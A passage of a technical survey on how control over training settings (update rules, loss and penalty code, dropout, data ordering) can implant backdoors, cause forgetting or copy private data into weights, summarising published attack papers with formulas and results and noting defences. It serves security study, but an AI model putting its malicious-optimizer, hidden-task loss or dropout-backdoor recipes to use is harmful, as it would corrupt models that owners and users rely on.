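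A general result does exist for classification. It requires data that some linear model can classify without error and a loss, such as the exponential loss, that keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction settles. With labels y_i of +1 or −1, the margin is

margin = smallest value of y_i · ⟨w, x_i⟩ over the dataset, divided by the norm of w

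Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent under a given norm approaches the largest possible margin in that norm, from any starting weights, as long as the steps are small enough. Gradient descent is steepest descent under the Euclidean norm. Steepest descent under the maximum norm changes every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of that weight's gradient. With (2, 1) as the only training point, the weights approach the direction (2, 1) under the Euclidean norm and (1, 1) under the maximum norm, which again give different predictions for the new input.

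*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* proves that Adam, like the sign rule, approaches the largest margin in the maximum norm. However, implementations of Adam add a tiny constant, often 0.00000001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites earlier proofs that with this constant, Adam eventually approaches the Euclidean solution instead. This happens because the gradients shrink during training. Once they are much smaller than the constant, the denominator hardly changes and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. A larger constant would make this happen sooner.

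Batch size can also affect which solution Adam approaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam approaches the Euclidean solution when it uses one example per update. Someone who can edit a configuration file could therefore change the solution by changing the batch size, without changing the optimizer's name. However, these theorems are about linear models, and an attacker couldn't use them to choose which inputs are affected.

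### Experiments on what optimizers change

A neural network's loss has many separate minima, so the optimizer's path can matter more than in a linear model. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that developers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as their speed.

To illustrate this, they trained a small network on three versions of MNIST, a handwritten digit dataset, one after the other, each with its pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam that handles weight decay separately) and Shampoo. Adam scales each weight's update separately, while Shampoo also partly accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimizer's settings separately and started all three from identical weights in each of ten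 repetitions.

At the end of training, the Shampoo network had the best average accuracy across the three versions. Training on each version stopped according to its test error, so Pascanu and colleagues attribute the advantage to less forgetting. The network's internal representations also took up fewer dimensions. In another test, networks learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, even at a lower learning rate, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

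These networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues compare the examples to thought experiments. If the effect carries over to larger models, someone could swap the optimizer to make a model forget more of its earlier training, but the researchers did not test this.

They also describe a learning rule designed to keep most of a network's weights near zero. The rule multiplies each weight's gradient by |w|^β. With β = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 1, a weight of 1 moves by 0.1 but a weight of 0.01 moves by only 0.001. Small weights barely change, so the network comes to rely on a few large ones. The evidence comes from an earlier method, Powerpropagation, which gets the same effect by rewriting the weights inside the model. This makes it plausible that a designer can select a general property through the learning rule alone. However, having few large weights is a property of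 the whole network and is unrelated to any particular trigger.

### Equal error, different forecasts

Changing a model's optimizer can leave its test error almost the same, so an owner who relies on that error may miss the change. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) show this in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility (how strongly a price moves) of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. They combined four architectures with three optimizers: SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update across its directions. They ran each of the 12 combinations 13 times and used a test set of 564,795 observations.

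The average normalised errors all lay between 0.5747 and 0.5905. In 59 of the 66 possible comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant. (A simple linear model did better than every network, at 0.5671.)

Models with similar errors can make different forecasts. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 8 and 12 are equally wrong but 4 apart. Random starting weights can also produce such differences, so Cortesi and colleagues did 36 more runs in which all the optimizers started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models trained with different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs of either optimizer alone. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The forecasts differed by 5% to 16.7% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the errors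 differed by less than 0.7% of it.

The differences also affected decisions based on the forecasts. Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to build portfolios of stocks with similar expected volatility. Two networks with the same architecture gave almost the same return for the risk taken, with Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411, but one required replacing 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. The comparison leaves out trading costs and includes years the models were trained on, so it is a poor guide to real profits.

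An owner who looked only at test error would probably miss a change of optimizer in a case like this. An attacker would have trouble planning the result, because no optimizer led to the least trading in every architecture. Each optimizer also had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay, so the differences may come partly from those settings. Volatility is very hard to predict, so many different models can do equally well. Cortesi and colleagues point out that in image and language tasks, changing the optimizer often changes accuracy as well.

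Several recent comparisons of optimizers for language models involve AdamW and Muon. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that a model forgets less if fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. In models with 1.2 billion weights, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) finds only a modest reduction in forgetting for the same shift in outputs. However, Muon spread its changes to each weight matrix over many more directions than AdamW did. The stable rank of the change, roughly the number of these directions, was between 359 and 656 for Muon and between 5 and 19 for AdamW.

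*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that whether Muon or AdamW is better for fine-tuning depends on how much data the model was pretrained on. An insider who swapped one optimizer for the other might cause some extra forgetting, but could not easily predict how much.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A larger change is to replace the fine-tuning method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from a dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods can use the same questions.

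Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared what models forget under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained each model on one new task, then measured the change in its accuracy on that task and the average change on several others. A larger model wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a program scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The table gives changes in percentage points.

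| Model | New task | Supervised: new task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: new task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
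| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The other tasks include two safety tests, but the averages don't show how much of the loss is a loss of safety.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and a robot-control model. They trained dozens of models with different settings, so a single bad learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

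They explain it with a toy task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit that is even or odd to match. Suppose that for one picture of an even digit, the original network gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" a probability of 10%, and odd digits the remaining 40%. Reinforcement learning rewards both 4 and 8, and can reach a perfect score by raising them in proportion, to 83% and 17%. If a supervised dataset labels the picture "8", training pushes 8 towards 100%. Both networks are now always right, but the second has moved much further from its old behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance between the new probabilities q and the old ones p:

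KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y))

The measure is 0.51 for the first network and 2.30 for the second. In the toy task, a curve based on it accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, and one based on the same measure with p and q exchanged accounted for 96%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the measure with p and q exchanged accounted for 71%.

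When Shenfeld and colleagues then chose supervised labels that kept the network as close as possible to its original behaviour, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend mainly on which answers the model learns from. Chen and colleagues similarly found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch. However, KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

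Studies disagree about the size of the gap. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that the method forgets far less than such reports suggest if developers choose the settings with older skills in mind. If so, careful developers can limit forgetting, but this offers less protection against tampering, because an attacker can choose the settings that cause the most forgetting.

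None of these studies involves an attacker. An insider could plausibly do harm by switching a project from reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning, and the new-task score might even improve if the task were instruction following. The insider could leave the stored data unchanged only if it already contained answers or if the training code had the model write them. Chen and colleagues found that training on answers written once by the original model also led to severe forgetting. The switch would damage old skills in general, without needing a trigger, and the insider would have little control over which skills suffered.

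### What a malicious update rule could do

An attacker who writes the update rule, instead of picking an existing one, has much more control. The rule can add a term of its own to every step:

w_new = w_old − η · g − ηκ · (w_old − v)

Here v is a set of target weights that the attacker chose, and κ is the strength of the pull towards them. If v is zero, this is ordinary weight decay. An optimizer that already includes weight decay would need only a small change to pull the weights towards v instead.

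In the example with one training point, the attacker might choose v = (1, −1), which also fits the data, since 2 − 1 = 1. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the pull moves each weight by 0.001 in the first step, while the gradient moves them by 0.2 and 0.1. But the gradient is zero on the line of exact solutions, so nothing there opposes the pull. After 5,000 steps, the weights are about (0.996, −0.992). The model still fits its training example, but its output on (1, −1.5) has changed from 0.1 to about 2.5. With v = (0, 1), the output would have changed to about −1.5.

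For a neural network, the attacker could train a backdoored model elsewhere on poisoned data and use its weights as v. Information about the trigger then enters the run through the optimizer, and the owner's dataset stays clean. The target weights would also have to perform well on the owner's data, or the gradient would oppose the pull towards them. The attack is best suited to fine-tuning a public model, because the attacker knows the starting weights and can prepare a target close to them. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which is hard to hide in a code library, but a change confined to a few layers could be much smaller.

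No published work seems to demonstrate an update rule that implants a chosen behaviour while the model trains only on clean data. The closest demonstrated attack is in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), where malicious training code creates poisoned inputs during the run and alters the loss. The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that a malicious optimizer would fail, because the calculation is simple and attackers have easier options. Without one, it is unclear how strong the pull must be in a large network and how much it would reduce ordinary accuracy.

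An untampered optimizer's bias can carry far less information than a pull towards a target v, which can contain millions of numbers. Choosing among 12 standard optimizers conveys less than 4 bits, so this choice, like the choice of learning rate, cannot specify a trigger. Evidence that Adam and SGD reach different solutions therefore does not show that either could implant a backdoor.

A simple check is to switch off weight decay and give a newly initialized optimizer a gradient of zero. SGD and Adam leave the weights unchanged, while the malicious rule changes them unless they already equal v. A rule that started moving the weights toward v only after thousands of updates would pass this check.

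Learned optimizers, which are small neural networks trained to produce weight updates, could make a hidden pull harder to find, because a reviewer would have to inspect a file of weights instead of a few lines of code. This is an inference. The experiments described here all use optimizers with written formulas and compute gradients by backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards from the loss through the layers, so they provide no evidence about learned optimizers or rules that don't use backpropagation.

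## Regularisation and the loss function

Someone who controls the loss can change the training objective, whatever the data and the learning rule. They can strengthen an ordinary penalty such as weight decay, add a penalty of their own, or rewrite the code that computes the loss. Unlike a single number such as the weight-decay coefficient, new code can contain a trigger, a list of secrets or a rule for picking out one class.

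### Weight decay and rare patterns

Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay. It adds half of α times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where α sets the strength of the decay. Training settles where the pull of the data and the pull of the penalty cancel:

λ_i(w_i − w_i*) + αw_i = 0, which gives w_i = w_i* · λ_i/(λ_i + α)

As in the earlier traffic-sign example, λ_i is the average square of feature i and w_i* is the weight that fits the data best. With α = 0.1, the model keeps 1/1.1 = 91% of the weight for colour (λ = 1) but only 0.01/0.11 = 9% of the weight for snow (λ = 0.01). With α = 0.001, it would keep 99.9% of the weight for colour and 91% of the weight for snow.

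A stronger regularisation penalty can stop a model from learning a rare pattern while barely affecting a common one. The result resembles stopping training too early, but extra epochs don't fix it because the penalty changes the solution that training converges to.

An L1 penalty, which adds α times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, can remove a rare pattern altogether. It moves each weight towards zero by α/λ_i and stops at zero. Suppose the best weights for colour and snow are both 1 without the penalty, and α = 0.02. The weight for colour falls only to 0.98. The shift for snow is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which exceeds the weight, so the weight becomes zero and snow has no effect on the model's output.

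If all weights share one α, an attacker cannot choose which rare pattern disappears. An attacker who gives each weight its own α could target snow and spare other rare features, at least in a linear model where a single weight represents snow. In a neural network, a pattern usually depends on many weights, which the attacker would have to find first. Both attacks are inferences from the formula.

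### Penalty strength and poisoned data

Weight decay also limits what a model learns from a few bad examples. A scratch that appears in one of 50,000 photographs has a λ_i of 0.00002. If training runs long enough, the model keeps 2% of the scratch's weight when weight decay is set to α = 0.001, and 95% when α = 0.000001. By this reasoning, someone could lower the weight decay to help an accomplice who poisons the data.

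*Mithridates* varied weight decay along with many other settings in its search for backdoor-resistant ones, so it gives little evidence about the penalty alone. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied the penalty by itself. They trained classifiers on three two-class tasks, such as telling a handwritten 0 from an 8, with 5,000 training images. The attacker could replace up to 1,750 of these and knew everything about the model and its defences. The attacker aimed to raise the overall error, so this is an availability attack with no trigger.

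The owner in these experiments also has a small trusted set of 500 or 1,000 clean images, and uses it to choose the penalty strength. Attacker and owner then work against each other:

min over penalty strength, max over poisoned images: loss of w* on the trusted set

Here w* stands for the weights learned from the poisoned data. The researchers compared this arrangement with three fixed penalty strengths for logistic regression, a linear classifier. With no penalty, or with a strength tuned beforehand on clean data, the test error rose sharply as the share of poison grew. A very strong fixed penalty limited the increase, but the model did worse without an attack, especially at telling aeroplanes from frogs. The strength chosen on the trusted set avoided both problems. It rose as the attacker added poison, then levelled off.

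L1 penalties and L2 penalties (the squared kind used in ridge regression) gave similar protection against poisoning. In small neural networks, the poison had more effect on the later layers, and giving each layer its own penalty strength could help. A larger trusted set wasn't always better, because the attacker also knew that set and could use it to design the poison.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the penalty. Their results still suggest that someone could quietly help a poisoner by tuning the weight decay once on clean data, writing the value into the configuration file, and never adjusting it again. Many honest teams probably do this already. It is less clear whether this would also help someone who wants a backdoor, since poisoning that raises the overall error works differently from poisoning that implants a trigger.

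### Penalties that copy data into the weights

An attacker can also use a penalty to encode a long message in a model's weights. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) examines what private data a dishonest supplier of training code could steal from a customer. The supplier never sees the data or the training run, and the code runs in an isolated environment and cannot send anything out. When training ends, the customer checks the model's accuracy and publishes the weights, which are the supplier's only source of information.

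At the start of the run, the malicious code makes a list of secret values from the training data, one for each weight in the model. For photographs, these can be the brightness values of the pixels. The code then adds this term to the loss:

C = −λ_c · |Σ(w_i − w̄)(s_i − s̄)| / (√Σ(w_i − w̄)² · √Σ(s_i − s̄)²)

Here s_i is the secret value for weight w_i, and w̄ and s̄ are the averages. The fraction is the size of the correlation between weights and secrets, from 0 to 1, and λ_c sets how strongly it affects the loss. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by making the weights correlate more strongly with the secrets.

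Suppose three pixels have brightness 0, 100 and 200. Weights of −0.02, 0 and 0.02 would correlate perfectly with them, and such small numbers don't look odd. The supplier recovers the picture by rescaling the weights to the range of pixel values, though the contrast may be wrong or the picture may come out as a negative. For text, the code gives each word a fixed list of random-looking numbers, and the supplier searches for the words whose numbers best match the weights.

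The number of weights limits how much data the term can store in them. The network that Song and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 460,000 weights. A greyscale CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so at one pixel per weight the network can hold at most 449 of the 50,000 training pictures. Their face network has 880,000 weights and uses pictures of 67 by 42 pixels, so it can hold at most 312 of about 10,000. The copies are less exact when the correlation is imperfect.

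The paper's most striking result is a text classifier that leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents. That result appears to come from a different method, which writes data into the lowest digits of the weights after training, so it does not measure how much the correlation term can recover. Song and colleagues report that every attack let them accurately extract part of the training data, and that the models' accuracy was virtually the same as that of models trained normally.

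They also designed a penalty that stores one bit in the sign of each weight:

P = (λ_s/n) · Σ max(0, −w_i·s_i)

Each s_i is now +1 or −1, and n is the number of weights. A weight adds to the loss only if its sign differs from s_i, and the amount is proportional to the weight's size. In the code, the penalty looks much like an ordinary L1 penalty. The CIFAR-10 network could hold 460,000 bits this way, enough for 56 greyscale images at eight bits per pixel.

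Another attack works even if the customer publishes only the model's answers. The malicious code adds made-up images to the training data, with labels that encode the secret. The supplier later submits the same images and reads the secret from the answers. The researchers reconstructed 17 complete training photographs from a classifier that only labels faces as male or female, which gives one bit per query.

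These attacks steal data and do not make the model misbehave, but they are relevant to implanted behaviour because a penalty can also reproduce the malicious update rule described earlier, which pulls the weights towards a target v. Adding (κ/2) Σᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ)² to the loss produces the same pull under plain gradient descent. This pull could reduce accuracy, but the results of Song and colleagues suggest that a network can follow an outside pattern with little loss. The comparison is loose because a stored picture remains recognisable despite small errors in many weights, whereas the weights of a backdoor have to work together.

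### Loss code that trains a second task

The simplest way to introduce a trigger into training through the loss is to make examples that contain it. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe an attacker who slips malicious loss code into a software project that others use for training. The attacker knows the task and the general kind of data, but never sees the dataset, the training run or the finished model.

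For each batch, the malicious code first computes the ordinary loss, ℓ_m. It then makes altered copies in memory, as in the earlier example of the yellow square, and computes a second loss, ℓ_b, on them. The training program receives a weighted sum:

ℓ = a_m·ℓ_m + a_b·ℓ_b

The rest of the program runs as usual, with the owner's optimizer and learning rate. Choosing a_m and a_b is difficult. If a_b is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, accuracy on ordinary inputs drops. An attacker who controls the training run could try several values, but this attacker has to finish the code in advance.

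The solution is to let the code compute the balance during training. It uses the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which looks for the weighted average of the two gradients with the smallest length:

minimise ‖a_m·∇ℓ_m + a_b·∇ℓ_b‖², where a_m and a_b are at least 0 and add up to 1

Suppose the gradient of the main task is (1, 0) and that of the hidden task is (0, 3). The shortest weighted average of the two uses a_m = 0.9 and a_b = 0.1, which gives (0.9, 0.3). A small step against this direction lowers both losses at the same rate, because its inner product with each gradient is 0.9. Equal coefficients would give (0.5, 1.5), and the hidden loss would fall nine times as fast as the main one.

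The table gives accuracy without and with the attack. The ImageNet task is to recognise objects from 1,000 classes in a collection of about 1.3 million photographs.

| Main task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Main accuracy | Hidden-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Pattern of 9 pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Pattern of 9 pixels | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
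| ImageNet, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% or 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

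A reviewer can set off the film-review backdoor without cooperating with the attacker, just by mentioning Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. This works even in a sentence that calls the film worse than Wood's. The face-counting model switches to a task its owner never intended and scores 62% on it, far above the 4% of an untampered model.

In the number-reading experiment, replacing equal fixed coefficients with MGDA raised accuracy from 94.5% to 96.0% on the main task, from 94.0% to 95.5% on multiplication and from 93.1% to 95.2% on addition. An attacker without MGDA would do almost as well here, though fixed coefficients might fail on another task.

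The extra computation takes time and memory. The code can use less of both by starting the attack only when the model is nearly trained, or by attacking only a tenth of the batches and replacing half the examples in each. On film reviews, accuracy on the main task was 90.4% to 91.2% with this lighter attack and 90.7% to 91.4% without an attack. The code can also add a third loss that trains the model to pass particular backdoor tests. On ImageNet, this lowered main-task accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

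A careful reader of the code could find the change. But in three popular code repositories that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the automatic tests checked only the shape of the loss (whether it is a single number, for example), not its value. They propose comparing the sequence of operations used to compute the loss, at every update, with a signed record of the sequence in the untampered code. Running the altered examples through the model adds operations, so the two would differ. This protection assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code, not the record or the optimizer.

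### Whether the data are still untouched

The blind attack counts as code poisoning under the earlier definition, even though poisoned files might produce the same model. One experiment suggests that the distinction matters in practice. It tested gradient shaping, a defence that limits the size of each gradient and adds noise so that a few unusual examples have little influence. This countered an attack that poisoned 1% of the dataset, but the malicious loss code still achieved 99% accuracy on the backdoor because it added the hidden task to every batch. An attacker could in principle put as many altered examples on disk, but an owner would be much more likely to notice them. Defences that inspect a suspicious dataset also cannot find altered examples that disappear after each update.

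The objection is stronger when applied to the wider question of what training settings can do. The malicious code contains the trigger, the wrong label and instructions for linking them, so its success is no evidence that someone could implant a trigger by changing the weight decay, or by any change that leaves the model learning only from the owner's examples. With Song and colleagues' correlation term, the model does learn only from those examples, with their original labels, but the term implants no trigger.

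### Choosing which units dropout switches off

An attacker can also tamper with dropout, which requires no altered examples. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes DropoutAttack, in which the attacker chooses which units to drop instead of leaving the choice random. Under the paper's rules, the attacked layer must still drop the expected share of units and output only values that honest dropout could produce. At a dropout rate r, each value is either set to zero or multiplied by 1/(1 − r) to make up for the dropped units. With a rate of 0.5, a value of 3 becomes 0 or 6, and the attacker can only choose between the two.

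Checking the data, the dropout rate and the output values would not reveal the attack, but passing these checks doesn't make an attack effective. In a first attempt, the researchers switched off every unit for the first half of the examples in each batch and none for the second half. They expected this to slow training badly, but after 12 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 79.4% instead of 82.8%, and the model could recover quickly. Half the examples in each batch were evidently enough to learn from, so a useful attack has to pick units according to what they contain.

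The min activation attack switches off the units with the largest values. These units probably carry most of the information that separates one class from another, and the weights attached to them get no update while they are off. The attack needs no labels, so a supplier of a corrupted software library could use it. It reduced all three models to roughly random guessing, but only at a high dropout rate. The models recovered at lower rates, and the CIFAR-100 model (trained on small photographs in 100 classes) did so at 0.1.

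The sample dropping attack drops all the units for examples of a chosen class, then drops enough other units to reach the required total. The model almost never learns from that class and almost never predicts it. The attack needs the true labels and a class whose share of the data is smaller than the dropout rate. The second condition is easy to meet when the rate is 0.5 and the class is 1% or 10% of the images. The attack is weaker if it drops only some of the units for the chosen class. When it dropped 90% of them, the model for handwritten digits learned the class almost normally.

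The subtlest attack, neuron separation, sets aside 10% of the units in the last dropout layer and keeps them switched off for every training example except a handful from the target class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, these units were active for only about six examples in the whole run. Because those examples all come from the target class, the units learn only to predict that class. Dropout is normally off once training ends, so the separated units then take part in every prediction and push uncertain predictions towards the target class. The other units have trained normally, so most predictions are still correct.

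The table compares each attack with honest training. Recall is the share of images in the target class that the model classifies correctly, and precision is the share of its assignments to that class that are correct.

| Attack | Dataset | Overall accuracy | Recall, target class | Precision, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min activation | MNIST | 97.4% → 12.1% | – | – |
| Min activation | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 10.5% | – | – |
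| Min activation | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 1.0% | – | – |
| Sample dropping | MNIST | 97.4% → 88.0% | 98.9% → 0.5% | – |
| Sample dropping | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 74.4% | 84.5% → 0% | – |
| Sample dropping | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 59.7% | 80.2% → 0% | – |
| Neuron separation | MNIST | 97.4% → 97.2% | 98.9% → 99.5% | 97.9% → 95.6% |
| Neuron separation | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 81.3% | 84.5% → 95.0% | 84.6% → 65.1% |
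| Neuron separation | CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 61.2% | 80.2% → 98.0% | 81.7% → 47.1% |

The target class in CIFAR-100 is apples. The test set has 100 images of apples and 9,900 of other things. The normally trained model misclassifies about 18 of those other images as apples, and the attacked model about 110. These extra errors hardly affect overall accuracy, so an owner would have to check precision for each class to see them.

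The neuron separation figures somewhat overstate the attack's performance, because they come from the best of five attacked runs, while the figures for honest training are averages of five. The best honest CIFAR-100 run reached 61.9%, so the attacked model's 61.2% doesn't mean that the attack improved it. A dishonest cloud company could train several models and deliver the most convincing one, but a software supplier who never sees the trained model could not.

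The researchers tested how few examples the attack needs by showing the separated units ten images, all in one epoch. In the first half of training on CIFAR-10, this lowered precision by about 20 percentage points, but the attack had less effect in later epochs. They also ran the attack in reverse, showing the separated units every class except the target, and the model then recognised the target less often.

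Neuron separation needs true labels, but a blind version doesn't. It groups the inputs to the last dropout layer, where images of the same class tend to produce similar values, and waits for a group of at least ten. It then carries out the attack once on ten of them. Results varied widely across 12 single runs on CIFAR-10. One run lowered a class's precision from 88.4% to 41.8% but also cut overall accuracy to 73.4%, while another lowered precision by only three points. The attacker also can't choose the class. In one run, six of the ten images belonged to one class, but the model became biased towards the class of the other four.

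Yuan and colleagues argue that such an attack is deniable because honest dropout could have picked the same units by chance. This is true, but it helps an attacker less than it seems to. In a layer of 100 units with a dropout rate of 0.5, honest dropout switches off every unit for a given example about once in 10^30. Anyone with a record of which units were dropped could rule out chance after seeing one such example. The attacker is protected mainly because owners rarely keep this record, which would be large.

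Access is a bigger obstacle. The researchers admit that their version takes about as much effort as modifying the training software, and someone who can modify that software could also use malicious loss code. They suggest that attacking the random-number generator might need less access, but did not try it. The attack doesn't affect models trained without dropout, and they tested it only on small image models and only on the last dropout layer. Their guess that larger models are more vulnerable rests on three pairs of model and dataset, in which model size and dataset difficulty rose together.

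### A backdoor that dropout activates

*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) uses dropout to create a behaviour that the attacker can switch on later, which none of the DropoutAttack variants does. The backdoor activates when a unit inside the network is dropped, so the attacker doesn't have to put a sticky note or a pixel pattern in the image.

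The attacker picks one or more target units. Most batches train normally, but in a random selection of them the code switches off the target units and replaces the correct labels with the attacker's chosen answer. The model learns to give that answer whenever those units are switched off. The attack leaves the stored data unchanged but, unlike DropoutAttack, also relies on false labels in memory.

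After training, the attacker has to leave dropout running at a very low rate while the model is in use. If there are N target units in one layer and the rate is R, the chance that all of them are off for a given query is

P = R^N

With one target unit and a rate of 0.1%, the backdoor should activate about once in every 1,000 queries. The attacker submits the same image repeatedly until it does. The chance of at least one activation in n queries is 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance of activation on a single query. This gives 39% for 500 queries, 78% for 1,500 and 92% for 2,500.

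On CIFAR-10, Salem and colleagues measured success rates of about 46%, 80% and 92%, and almost 100% for 5,000 queries. The calculation probably underestimates the rate for 500 queries because the measured rate covers all test images, and about a tenth of them already belong to the attacker's chosen class. Counting these as successes raises the predictions to 45%, 80% and 93%.

The attack reduced accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 1.1 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. With a higher dropout rate, the attacker needs fewer queries, but the model becomes less reliable for everyone. On MNIST, 100 queries were enough for the attack to succeed every time at a dropout rate of 10%, but accuracy and the consistency of the answers fell. More target units make accidental activation rarer but the attack harder. With 50 units and a rate of 10%, the attack succeeded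 in only 15% of cases after 5,000 queries.

Thousands of identical queries would be conspicuous in many systems, and impossible at a door with a face scanner. Salem and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this by setting the model's random seed and counting the queries to work out when the backdoor will next activate. The attacker could then submit the image at that moment, or use up the queries before it so that someone else gets the wrong answer. They report no test of either approach, and the count would be wrong if other users sent queries the attacker didn't know about.

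The attack also requires control over how the model runs after training. If the owner runs the trained model with dropout off, as is usual, the target units are always present and the backdoor stays inactive. An attacker who only tampers with training therefore cannot rely on the attack, but a company that both trains the model and runs it for the customer could.

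## The order in which data are presented

Training programs usually shuffle the dataset before each epoch. Someone who controls the shuffling can choose the order in which the model trains on the examples without changing the examples, their labels or the loss function.

### Why order matters

Two examples and a single weight are enough to show the effect. Suppose the losses are (w − 0)²/2 and (w − 1)²/2, so the first example pulls w towards 0 and the second pulls it towards 1. The gradients are w and w − 1. Training starts at w = 0 and makes one update per example.

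If the example at 0 comes first, its gradient is 0 and w stays at 0. The example at 1 then has a gradient of −1, which moves w to η. In the opposite order, the first update moves w to η. The example at 0 then has a gradient of η, so the second update reduces w to η − η². The two results differ by η². With a learning rate η of 0.1, the final values are 0.1 and 0.09.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, use the general version of this calculation. For one epoch of SGD with N batches, it is

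w_end = w_start − η · Σ_j ∇L_j + η² · Σ_j Σ_{k<j} ∇²L_j · ∇L_k + terms of order N³η³

L_j is the loss on the j-th batch, and ∇²L_j is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that batch's gradient changes as the weights move. Everything on the right is computed at the starting weights. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it. In the example above, every second derivative is 1. The single pair contributes 1 × 0 = 0 if the example at 0 comes first and 1 × (−1) = −1 if it comes second, which gives η and η − η² again.

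Differences of η² can add up to a large effect because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of batches. With 1,000 copies of each example and a learning rate of 0.01, w ends above 0.9999 if all the zeros come first and below 0.0001 if all the ones come first. A random order nearly always leaves w between 0.4 and 0.6. The expansion is no longer accurate here, because the terms it leaves out have become large. The gap arises because each update multiplies the contribution of all earlier examples by 1 − η, so the last examples count most.

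Order has a lasting effect here because no single value of w fits both examples. In linear regression with more weights than examples, SGD that starts from zero and reaches an exact fit will reach the same one whatever the data order, learning rate or batch size, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

### Sorting examples by their loss

In most of Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, the attacker cannot see the model. Malicious code between the stored data and the training program intercepts the batches. During the first epoch, it passes them on unchanged, keeps a copy, and uses them to train its own small network, called a surrogate. From then on, it computes the surrogate's loss on every stored example, sorts the examples by that loss, and delivers them in the new order. The code sorts by loss because examples with a large loss usually have large gradients, and maximising the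 order-dependent term directly would take too much computation.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the code in the sampling software, the storage system, the operating system or even the disk. Hiding it in the disk seems far-fetched, because the code has to train a second network and score the whole dataset in every epoch.

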